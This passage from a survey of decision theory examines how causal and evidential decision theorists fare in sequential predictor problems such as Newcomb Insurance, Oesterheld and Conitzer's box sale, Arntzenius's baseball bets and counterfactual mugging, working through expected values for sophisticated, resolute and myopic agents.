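bet that it was right: 25R − 75(1 − R) = 100R − 75

bet that it was wrong: 75(1 − R) − 25R = 75 − 100R.

If R is above 0.75, she should bet that the prediction was right. This holds under both CDT and EDT, because neither bet can affect the prediction, and by now she knows which boxes she chose and can use that as evidence.

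She then turns to the boxes, knowing how she will bet. If she thinks that the predictor expected one box with probability p, then under CDT

U(one box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(both boxes) = 25p + 25(1 − p) = 25.

Taking one box is better if p is above one half, and taking both is better if p is below one half. In Newcomb's original problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever p is, but p matters here because she wins her bet only if her choice matches the prediction.

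Whichever she chooses, another plan would have paid $50 more. If she takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, she gets $125 or −$75, depending on the prediction. She would have got $175 or −$25 by taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong. If she takes both boxes and bets that the prediction was right, she gets $25 for certain, but she would have got $75 for certain by taking one box and betting that it was wrong.

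An EDT agent also bets that the prediction was right. Given that bet, taking one box is worth 200R − 75 dollars and taking both is worth $25, so she takes one box. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, her plan is worth $123 on average, the most of the four plans, and she would choose the same plan if she could settle both acts at once. Her plan is dominated too, but she need not see that as a flaw. According to Weirich (2015), in a review also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed accepts dominance reasoning only when the options are not evidence about the state of the world. Causal decision theorists accept it whenever the options have no influence on that state.

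### From single choices to sequences

Ahmed traces the dominance argument for two-boxing to the general principle that an agent should not choose an act if they know that some identifiable alternative would leave them better off. He thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports a sequential version, which says that an agent should not make a series of choices if they know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave them better off. A sophisticated CDT agent breaks the sequential principle in Newcomb Insurance. Ahmed concludes that the original principle is "completely unmotivated", which would deprive two-boxers of their main argument.

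They might still have others, such as one Spencer and Wells base on a principle linking rational choice to guidance and to the value an act actually produces.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz keeps the original principle, which he finds plausible because people should make the most of the situation they are in, but rejects its extension. When the agent chooses her boxes, she does not control the later bet, and when she bets, she no longer controls the boxes. She should therefore treat her future acts like those of another person. If two people both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, each would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone, so it gives neither a reason to cooperate. Weirich similarly holds that a person directly controls only the options in front of her, and that one should judge a sequence by judging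 each choice in it, not by comparing it with other sequences.

The figures support this reply. Suppose the agent takes one box, as the predictor expected, and bets that the prediction was right. She gets $125. To get $175, she would have to change both acts. She would get only $25 if she changed just the boxes and $75 if she changed just the bet, so she has no reason to change either act alone.

A defender of resolute choice could answer that a person, unlike two prisoners, can coordinate with herself by making a plan and keeping it. But resolve does not clearly help in this case. If a resolute CDT agent makes her plan after the prediction, she rules out the two dominated plans and resolves to bet that the prediction was wrong. On average, she gets $75 if she also takes one box and loses $23 if she takes both. A sophisticated CDT agent who takes one box averages $123. A resolute agent can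 match this if she makes her plan before the prediction, because her plan then influences what the predictor puts in the box. Newcomb Insurance therefore distinguishes the two kinds of CDT agent, but the resolute one does not always end up richer.

### When the best plan is not the one to carry out

Schwarz acknowledges that his reply leaves a puzzle. The plans that look best to a CDT agent in Newcomb Insurance all include a bet that she will refuse to make. Preferences often change between a plan and its execution because tastes change or new information arrives, but here the agent wants money throughout and learns nothing about the prediction except what follows from her own choice. One might expect dynamic consistency under these conditions.

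Choosing a whole plan is also harder than it looks from the table. Suppose she settles on taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. She should then expect that the predictor foresaw two-boxing, in which case taking one box with the same bet would pay $100 more. If she switches to that plan, she should expect that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, which makes her previous plan better again. An option is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure she will choose it. None of the four plans is ratifiable with a near-perfect predictor.

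In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz therefore adds a fair coin, which the agent may toss to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees whether she will use the coin but cannot foresee how it will land. The only plan she can now rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong. This is worth $125 if the predictor expected one box and $25 if it expected both. The two predictions are equally likely if she tosses the coin, so the plan is worth $75.

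If she instead chooses one step at a time and expects to bet that the prediction was right, taking one box and taking both are each ratifiable. Once she is sure she will take one box, she expects $125 from taking one and only $25 from taking both. Once she is sure she will take both, she expects −$75 from taking one and $25 from taking both. Schwarz distinguishes two forms of CDT. Under permissive CDT, she may choose any ratifiable option. Under best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, she must choose the ratifiable option with the best expected result, so she takes one box and bets that the prediction was right. The plan she could rationally choose as a whole is then one she cannot rationally carry out, so dynamic consistency fails.

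Here she gets $125 without the power to choose a whole plan, but only $75 with it. An agent who controls both acts cannot rationally settle on one-boxing, so the predictor is less likely to have put $100 in the box for her. Schwarz concludes that she should not bind her later choice even if she can, whereas in Newcomb's problem with an earlier choice she should pay to bind herself.

Permissive CDT avoids this conflict. Schwarz shows that, given some assumptions about how an agent imagines her alternatives, permissive CDT allows her to carry out, step by step, any plan it allows her to choose. The possible exceptions are unusual cases where she does not know how her later self would choose between equally good options. But in another of Ahmed's cases, permissive CDT seems to allow something worse than inconsistency.

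### A certain loss

In Psycho Insurance, the agent may press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 otherwise. Before she learns the prediction, she may also bet that it was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not.

| Plan | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
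| Press and do not bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Do not press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Do neither | $0 | $0 |

She will take the bet if she thinks the predictor is more than 75 per cent accurate. Suppose she foresees this, and let q be the probability that the predictor expected her to press. Under CDT, pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing is worth 0.5(1 − q) − 1.5q = 0.5 − 2q. If q is above one half, pressing is worth more, so she presses, takes the bet and loses 50 cents for certain, although she could have done neither and lost nothing.

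Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that q should change as the agent deliberates. As she becomes convinced that she will not press, she should also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this. Pressing and not pressing are both ratifiable, but not pressing is worth $0.50 and pressing −$0.50, so under best-equilibrium CDT she does not press. Permissive CDT seems to allow either, and Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium form. A causal decision theorist may therefore have to choose between a theory that allows a sure loss and one under which an agent sometimes cannot rationally carry out the best plan.

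Schwarz is not sure that permissive CDT allows the loss. The calculation assumes that the agent would take the bet even if she had not pressed. But suppose she is certain that the predictor expects her to press. Had she refrained, she might have concluded that the predictor had made a mistake, and declined the bet. Refraining would then have left her with $0, which is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing would not be ratifiable. Backward induction generally faces the same difficulty, because it requires working out what a rational agent would believe and do after a choice she would never rationally make.

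Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a harder case for both forms, which he also put to Schwarz in a comment. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with and left it empty. The next box in the cycle holds $100, and the one after that holds a bill for $100. The agent picks a box and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one.

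Suppose she picked A, and let x be the probability that the predictor expected her to keep it rather than exchange it for B. Under CDT, keeping A is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is worth $40 more whatever x is, so she pays to exchange. Because the predictor foresaw this, B is empty and she loses $60, whereas an agent who predictably keeps her box loses nothing.

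Schwarz accepted that she has to exchange the box if the predictor can foresee even how her indecision will end, and he found the case worrying. Gallow still urges caution. He thinks causal decision theorists need a better account of when one decision counts as part of a larger one. With that account, he argues, they would make the same choices whether they chose step by step or chose a whole plan.

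### An offer of two boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument starts with a single choice, so it does not depend on any principle about sequences. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy. If he expected her to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. They both know that his predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and she has no random device that he cannot predict.

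A buyer finds money in her box only when the seller was wrong about her, so on average she gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. For a CDT agent, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller expected her to buy the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that he expected her to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

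(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1.

At least one of the boxes must then be at least 50% likely to contain money. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she treats her purchase as evidence about the prediction and values the contents at only $0.75.

The set-up resembles Spencer and Wells's case with the $40 envelope, except that the CDT agent loses her own money instead of only missing a gain. She could have kept the money by walking away, so she cannot reply that she never had a chance to do better. Oesterheld and Conitzer also argue that people are so unlikely to meet Newcomb's problem that following a theory that does badly in it may do them no harm, whereas anyone who can predict a CDT agent has an incentive to make her this offer.

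The seller does not have to be a very good predictor. If he is right with probability 1/2 + ε, he can replace the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). A CDT agent will still buy, because she thinks the probability that one of the boxes contains the money is at least 1/2. The seller profits because the box she buys contains the money with probability only 1/2 − ε. At 75 per cent accuracy, he can use any sum between $2 and $4, and at 51 per cent he could use $2.02.

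### Paying to avoid the offer

The single offer costs a CDT agent money on average, but with luck she can avoid a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers over time that guarantees a loss. To get one, they added a choice before the purchase. They could instead have let the buyer, who regrets her purchase, return the box for a small fee, but a buyer who foresaw this might not buy the box at all.

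The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and offers the buyer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if she pays him $0.20. He has not tried to predict whether she will accept, and she cannot commit in advance to buying nothing on Tuesday.

A sophisticated CDT agent knows on Monday that she will buy a box if the sale goes ahead. Since she is not choosing that purchase now, she evaluates it as an outside observer would and expects to lose 25 cents. So she pays the 20 cents and loses money for certain, though she could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

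Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an EDT agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so they attribute the loss to Tuesday's purchase. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, gives a similar diagnosis. While choosing an act, a CDT agent ignores what it indicates about the past, but she uses the same evidence in her later decisions. Ahmed thinks the mistake is to give agents a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, from which they disregard connections that any observer can see.

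Schwarz's point about control fits Monday's choice well. The agent treats her Tuesday self as another person who is about to make a bad purchase, and pays to prevent it. But the point helps less with Tuesday's choice, when she has full control over whether to buy and still buys, though on Monday she expected the purchase to lose money.

A resolute CDT agent compares whole plans on Monday. Refusing both offers is 20 cents better than paying to cancel, whatever is in the boxes, so she never adopts a plan that includes the fee. This protects her from the certain loss. But the seller made his prediction on Sunday, so on Monday she evaluates the plan of buying a box just as she would evaluate the single offer. One of the boxes seems worth at least 50 cents more than its price, so she resolves to buy it and loses 25 cents on average.

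She escapes completely only if she learns of the arrangement before Sunday, because her plan then influences the prediction. The best plan is to refuse both offers. Keeping to it on Tuesday requires resolve, because buying a box would then have a positive expected return. If the seller's mistakes are split evenly between the two boxes, each box contains $3 with probability 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, so the expected gain from buying one is 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625.

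| Agent | Monday | Tuesday | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic CDT | Refuses to pay | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| Sophisticated CDT | Pays to cancel | No sale | −$0.20, for certain |
| Resolute CDT, with a plan made on Monday | Refuses to pay | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| Resolute CDT, with a plan made before Sunday | Refuses to pay | Buys nothing | $0 |
| EDT of any kind | Refuses to pay | Buys nothing | $0 |

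The sophisticated agent therefore loses less on average than a resolute agent who makes her plan on Monday, even though only the sophisticated agent is certain to lose.

CDT agents change their minds about Newcomb's problem once the predictor has acted, and EDT agents change theirs once they see into transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the conflict between Monday and Tuesday harder to excuse because no such event separates the two days. The predictor acts before Monday, and the buyer learns nothing about the boxes overnight.

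### Unpredictable buyers

The seller can profit from any predictive accuracy above one half, so a defender of CDT who denies that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough to make these offers must assume that the agent is completely unpredictable. People rarely are, even when they would benefit from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost against human opponents, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who knows its code can predict it perfectly.

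If the seller could not foresee the result of a coin toss, a buyer who used one to choose a box would find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better. At most, she is indifferent, and some CDT agents might break ties in a predictable way, such as alphabetically. The seller could also empty both boxes if he saw her toss a coin. Tossing it would then lose her money, so a CDT agent would buy a box without tossing, and the seller could again predict which one.

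Ratificationists try to make the coin part of the theory by requiring the agent to choose a ratifiable option. This gives the usual result in Newcomb's problem, where only two-boxing is ratifiable. In the sale, none of the three options is ratifiable. If she is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better. If she is sure she will buy nothing, both boxes probably contain $3 and she should buy one. With a coin the seller can't predict, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable. But suppose the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever he expects her to toss a coin. Once she is sure she will toss it, she would rather buy nothing, so again no option is ratifiable.

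A causal decision theorist might instead dismiss the sale as too strange to matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They doubt that many decision theorists will find the reply attractive, since the sale is much like Newcomb's problem, which is meant to show what is distinctive about CDT. Someone might also question whether Dutch books reveal irrationality at all, but people often use them to argue for maximising expected utility, and it would be odd to trust them there and not here.

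### Revising CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider what they call policy-CDT, in which the agent follows the policy she would have committed to before her first decision. They compare it to McClennen's resolute choice. Policy-CDT avoids the 20-cent fee, but it makes no difference to the single offer, where there is no earlier decision.

It also makes some choices depend on trivial details. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. As of Thursday, the best policy is to take one box, so she takes one on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would have been on Saturday, after the prediction, and she would have taken both. Now suppose the buyer's spouse, who shares her bank account and her beliefs, decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents. Two ordinary CDT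 agents would lose the money just as one does, but it is unclear whether policy-CDT should treat the couple's choices as a single policy.

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, tries to remove the conflict by having the agent evaluate her present and future acts in the same way. The proposal responds to the philosopher Jack Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, according to which, roughly, a rational agent should prefer a decision that guarantees her a sum to one that forces a smaller sum on her. The buyer who pays on Monday violates this principle because she accepts a certain loss of 20 cents even though Tuesday's sale guarantees her $0 if she wants it. Rothfus's theory satisfies the principle in the sequential problem that Spencer used against CDT, but Rothfus also shows that evaluating present and future acts alike is not enough to satisfy it in every case.

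Another revision changes the buyer's beliefs instead of her way of planning. She could consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. If she judges each option by the set that is worst for it, she buys nothing. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is worth $1,000 more on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this revision worth exploring, and it is the only one of these revisions that deals with the single offer while keeping the case for two-boxing. It requires giving up the idea that a rational agent acts on a single set of probabilities.

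Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the single offer, and to some extent the sequence, is a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. One could respond by adopting EDT, which avoids both losses. However, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that any decision theory satisfying two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent under the assumptions critics use to argue that CDT and EDT are inconsistent. If so, the conflict between Monday and Tuesday is not by itself a reason to prefer EDT, and the case against CDT has to rest on the money it loses.

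## A bet with foreknowledge that costs evidential decision theorists money

An EDT agent avoids both of those losses but loses money on other bets. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes a series of bets in which the agent learns beforehand whether she will win, and loses money because she acts on that information.

The New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90 per cent of them. Before each game, the agent must back one team or the other:

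| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Back the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

Just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win the bet, but not which team will win.

### Why an EDT agent backs the Red Sox

Before the announcement, an EDT agent ranks the plan of backing the Yankees first. But suppose she hears that she will win. If she backs the Yankees, they must be about to win, which gets her $1. If she backs the Red Sox, they must be about to win, which gets her $2. The same reasoning applies when she hears that she will lose:

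| Announcement | Value of backing the Yankees | Value of backing the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| She will win | $1 | $2 |
| She will lose | −$2 | −$1 |

Backing the Red Sox is better by $1 in both rows, so she always backs them. But the Yankees win nine games in ten, so she usually hears that she will lose, and she loses 70 cents a game on average.

Arntzenius uses the same bets to illustrate a fallacy. Someone who has heard no announcement might reason that she should back the Red Sox because that bet pays more if she wins and costs less if she loses. This ignores that she is much more likely to win if she backs the Yankees. An EDT agent avoids the mistake before the announcement because she weights winning and losing by their probabilities given each bet. After the announcement, she is certain to win or certain to lose whichever bet she considers, so the weighting no longer favours the Yankees.

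Arntzenius thinks rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. He defends a principle called Weak Desire Reflection, which implies that the value someone now gives an act should equal the value she expects to give it after learning more. He compares her future self to a friend who has the same aims and initial beliefs but knows more, and who can tell her what to do but nothing else. He argues that she should take the friend's advice, so she should also trust her better-informed future self.

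The EDT agent violates this principle. She values the Yankees bet at $0.70 before the announcement. If she expects to back the Red Sox, she has a 90 per cent chance of hearing that she will lose, so the value she expects to give the Yankees bet afterwards is

0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × (−$2) = −$1.70.

### Paying for silence

A sophisticated EDT agent foresees that she will back the Red Sox if she hears the predictor's announcement. Without it, she will back the Yankees and do $1.40 better per game on average, so she should pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear it. Wells describes a version in which a single fee stops the announcements for the whole series. A myopic EDT agent sees no reason to pay, hears the announcements, and loses money.

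A resolute EDT agent listens for free and still bets on the Yankees, winning an average of 70 cents a game. In one game out of ten, she hears that she will lose and bets on the Yankees anyway, knowing she will lose $2. Her resolution passes Gauthier's test over the whole series but fails it in each of those games, because without the resolution she would have bet on the Red Sox and won $2.

She cannot improve her plan by switching to the Red Sox whenever she hears that she will lose, because a perfect predictor can make a true announcement before every game only if she would make the same bet whatever she heard. Suppose she has the switching policy and the Red Sox are about to win. If she hears that she will win, she backs the Yankees and loses, and if she hears that she will lose, she backs the Red Sox and wins, so either announcement would be false. The opposite policy causes the same problem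 whenever the Yankees are about to win.

### Ahmed and Price's reply

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) object that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when it is coherent to believe in retrocausality (causation that runs backward in time).

The problem with switching partly supports this objection. The agent seems free to respond to the announcement, yet the predictor's perfect record depends on her not doing so. One way to avoid this problem is to let the predictor make mistakes. Suppose the announcement is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever team she backs and whichever team wins. An agent who switches then makes some announcements false. After hearing that she will win, an EDT agent values the Red Sox bet at $1.75 and the Yankees bet at about $1. After hearing that she will lose, she values them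 at about −$1 and −$1.75. She still backs the Red Sox either way, so her loss does not depend on a perfect predictor.

Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages the results over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who accepts that the argument against EDT fails, explains the difficulty by distinguishing the agent's position before the announcement from her position after it. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox backers make $2 and Yankees backers make $1. Among people who hear that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Red Sox backers do better in both groups but worse overall, because 90 per cent of them are in the losing group, compared with 10 per cent of Yankees backers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

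Before the announcement, an EDT agent compares everyone who bets on the Yankees with everyone who bets on the Red Sox, and she prefers to bet on the Yankees. Afterwards, she compares only bettors who have heard the same announcement, and she prefers to bet on the Red Sox. Both times, she prefers the bet that she then expects to do better.

Two-boxers make a similar defense in Newcomb's problem by comparing only people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. But a two-boxer does not know which group she is in, while the bettor does. An EDT agent can consistently care about this difference, since EDT requires her to use the evidence she has. The reply therefore defends each of her rankings, but she still switches from one to the other, and before the announcement she has a reason to avoid hearing it.

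### What a causal agent should do

According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent backs the Yankees every time and averages 70 cents a game. Her bet doesn't affect which team wins, so she weights the results by their unconditional probabilities, which he takes to be 90 and 10 per cent even after the announcement. In a footnote, he says this assumes the agent has no beliefs about which bet she will make.

Wells argues that an agent who knows that she follows CDT cannot satisfy that assumption. Let b be her probability, after the announcement, that she will back the Yankees. If she has heard that she will lose, the Yankees will win only if she backs the Red Sox, so the probability that they will win is 1 − b. Under CDT,

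U(Yankees) = (1 − b) − 2b = 1 − 3b

U(Red Sox) = −(1 − b) + 2b = 3b − 1.

She should bet on the Red Sox if b is above one third and on the Yankees if it is below. Once she is confident of making either bet, the other looks better, as with the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. Arntzenius proposes that deliberation in unstable cases should end in a state of partial confidence that the agent has no reason to adjust. Here she would settle at b = 1/3, where both bets have an expected value of zero.

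If she has heard that she will win her bet, the probability that the Yankees will win is b. Once she is sure that she will back the Yankees, she expects to gain $1 by doing so and lose $1 by switching. If she is instead sure that she will back the Red Sox, both amounts are $2. Both bets are therefore ratifiable, but under the best-equilibrium form of CDT that Schwarz prefers, she should back the Red Sox.

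A CDT agent who knows all this cannot count on backing the Yankees every time. Wells concludes that she would also pay to silence the predictor and would then do no better than a sophisticated EDT agent.

This difficulty is part of a wider dispute about foreknowledge, which Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defines as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. Lewis thought cases of foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but Gallow argues that they raise no new difficulty for CDT.

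One of Gallow's examples has much the same structure as the baseball bets. Santa has left one present for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a decorative sticker on either present, and a reliable oracle has told her that the one she chooses will contain the toy. Under EDT, she should put the sticker on her own present if she wants the toy. Under CDT, it makes no difference where she puts it, because the sticker does not affect what is inside.

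Christopher Hitchcock proposes a theory that departs from CDT in such cases. The agent first works out what each act would bring about without using the oracle's news, and then updates the result on that news. Under this rule, she should put the sticker on her own present. In the baseball case, the rule gives the same values as EDT, so she would back the Red Sox after either announcement. Gallow rejects Hitchcock's theory by imagining that the sister chooses instead, and pays $90 to put the sticker on her own present. Someone who could see inside the presents would know that she was wasting her money.

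A causal decision theorist might instead defend the Yankees bet by using objective chances, as Lewis's version of CDT does. If the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game and the announcement doesn't change that chance, backing them is still worth $0.70. Gallow shows the danger of this approach with a bet that gains $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. An oracle has already told the agent that the coin will land tails. If she keeps using a 50 per cent chance of heads, the bet is worth $25 and she should accept it, even though she knows she will lose.

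Some philosophers reply that foreknowledge of tails makes the chance of tails higher than 50 per cent. Gallow instead requires CDT to hold fixed everything the agent's act does not affect, including how the coin lands, so the agent refuses the bet. In the baseball case, this means holding fixed which team wins, so the value of each bet again depends on what the agent expects to do.

Gallow regards this dependence as a real flaw in CDT but an old one, since it already arises in the choice between Damascus and Aleppo. He also thinks that CDT captures something true in such cases. Suppose the bettor hears that she will lose. Whichever bet she then makes, the other would have been better. If she backs the Yankees, the Red Sox win, and a bet on the Red Sox would have made her $2. If she backs the Red Sox, the Yankees win, and a bet on the Yankees would have made her $1.

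### Wells's equal-opportunity case

Wells designed another case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a CDT agent's choice does not depend on what she expects to do. It adds a predictor and a light to his earlier example, in which a fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000.

After the coin toss, the predictor predicts whether she will pay for the box and sets the light by this rule:

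| Contents | Predicted that she would take it for free | Predicted that she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by a second coin toss |
| Invoice | On or off, by a second coin toss | Off |

Before she decides about the box, she can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If an EDT agent sees that the light is on, paying for the box would mean that the predictor expected her to pay, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free would mean that the predictor expected that, and a cheque would then be twice as likely as an invoice. This is worth

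2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

If the light is off, similar reasoning gives about −$3,667 for paying and −$4,000 for taking the box for free, so she pays whether the light is on or off. Wells shows that she also pays in both cases when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate.

Before she looks, however, the cheque and the invoice are equally likely whatever she goes on to do, so taking the box for free is worth $1,000 in expectation and paying for it is worth −$2,000. A sophisticated EDT agent foresees that the light will lead her to pay for the box, so she pays $2,000 not to see it and takes the box for free. A CDT agent has no reason to avoid the light, because she knows that paying for the box never changes what is inside and takes it for free whatever she sees.

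| Agent | The light | The box | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic EDT | Looks | Pays $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Sophisticated EDT | Pays $2,000 not to look | Takes it for free | −$1,000 |
| Resolute EDT | Looks | Takes it for free | $1,000 |
| CDT of any kind | Looks | Takes it for free | $1,000 |

EDT agents cannot blame their poverty on the predictor, as two-boxers do, because the coin settled the contents of the box before the predictor was involved, so everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque. Wells concludes that the sophisticated EDT agent is poorer because EDT gives her bad advice, and he rejects the theory.

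An EDT agent might reply that she loses money only because she cannot bind herself. Wells answers that CDT agents cannot bind themselves here either, yet they do better, so the inability to bind oneself does not explain the difference. But a resolute EDT agent also cannot bind herself, and she does as well as the CDT agent. Someone who accepts resolute choice can therefore blame the loss on sophisticated choice instead of EDT. Wells could still reply that a CDT agent gets the $1,000 without acting against her own ranking.

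Wells also finds it strange that an EDT agent would bind herself to choose as a CDT agent does if she could. The EDT agent expects to stay rational, keep all her information and want the same things throughout, so she has none of the usual reasons to distrust her later self. But a sophisticated CDT agent who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction is made would also bind herself, in her case to take one box as an EDT agent does.

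### Ahmed's answer

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT agents have the same opportunities as CDT agents but end up poorer. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have equal opportunities but end up worse off.

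The comparison depends on how we divide the example into decisions. If an EDT agent chooses both steps at once, she looks at the light, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. If her first decision comes after she has seen the light, she pays for the box, and among people who have seen the same light, those who pay do better on average. She does worse only if she chooses one step at a time and treats her later choice as something to predict.

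At the first step, looking is worth $1,000 to a CDT agent and −$2,000 to a sophisticated EDT agent, because they will respond to the light differently. An evidential decision theorist could call this a difference in opportunity. Wells could answer that both agents can take the box for free after looking, but only one does. The two sides disagree about whether an agent's later choice is one of the circumstances she faces or something she should be judged by.

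Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, gives another case of choice over time in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. He does not treat such results as decisive, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT encourages people to manage the news irrationally, but do not think Newcomb's problem shows this, since other theories also support taking one box there. Paying to avoid a true announcement or the sight of a light is a clearer example of managing the news.

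### When plan and act come apart

Arntzenius shows that CDT agents satisfy Weak Desire Reflection in Newcomb's problem. A rational agent cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower her unconditional probabilities for what the boxes contain. But she can sometimes foresee, as the bettor does, how evidence will change the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

However, this result covers only changes caused by new evidence. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale, the CDT agent's ranking changes between Monday and Tuesday without any new evidence. So neither theory of expected utility guarantees that an agent will carry out the plan she ranked first, even if her tastes stay the same.

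## Counterfactual mugging and plans that were never made

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box still gets $1 million, and a hitchhiker who pays her driver has at least been rescued from the desert. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent gives up money and gets nothing in return.

An honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have handed over the $100 on tails. She first hears of the game when the predictor tells her the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet the predictor again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

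### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, if the predictor makes no mistakes, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A much worse predictor would do. If it is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, the two policies are worth 5,000R − 50 and 5,000(1 − R) dollars, so paying is better whenever R is above 0.505.

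Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and causes nothing good, so under CDT she should refuse. She should also refuse under EDT. Her payment would be excellent evidence that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she already knows that the coin landed tails. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both theories are dynamically inconsistent here, since their followers refuse when asked but beforehand would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

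On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world, so the agent might pay to benefit a version of herself who saw heads. Nesov also rules out this reason for paying by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically all such worlds.

One commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had kept the $10,000 because the agent would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely, the commenter argues, so she should want to be that sort of person, and such a person pays when asked. Another commenter objects that the results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed.

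The same discussion includes a more everyday comparison. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While the agent is out, a neighbour buys one for her for $100. It loses, and he asks her for the $100. Many people would pay him. But they will see the neighbour again, and he might have handed over the winnings even to someone who would never have covered a loss. The comparison therefore gives only weak support to paying a stranger who would have awarded the prize only to someone willing to pay after losing.

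The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. CDT and EDT agents who know how the coin landed still refuse, because the $10,000 depends on what they would have done on the other result. Nobody loses by having the policy of paying in this version, whereas half of the people who have it in Nesov's game lose $100.

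### Adopted and hypothetical plans

If the agent learns of the game before the predictor examines her, sophisticated and resolute choice differ in the usual way. The sophisticated agent foresees that she will refuse to pay, so she expects to win nothing and should pay up to $4,950 to bind herself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses. The resolute agent adopts the plan of paying and carries it out.

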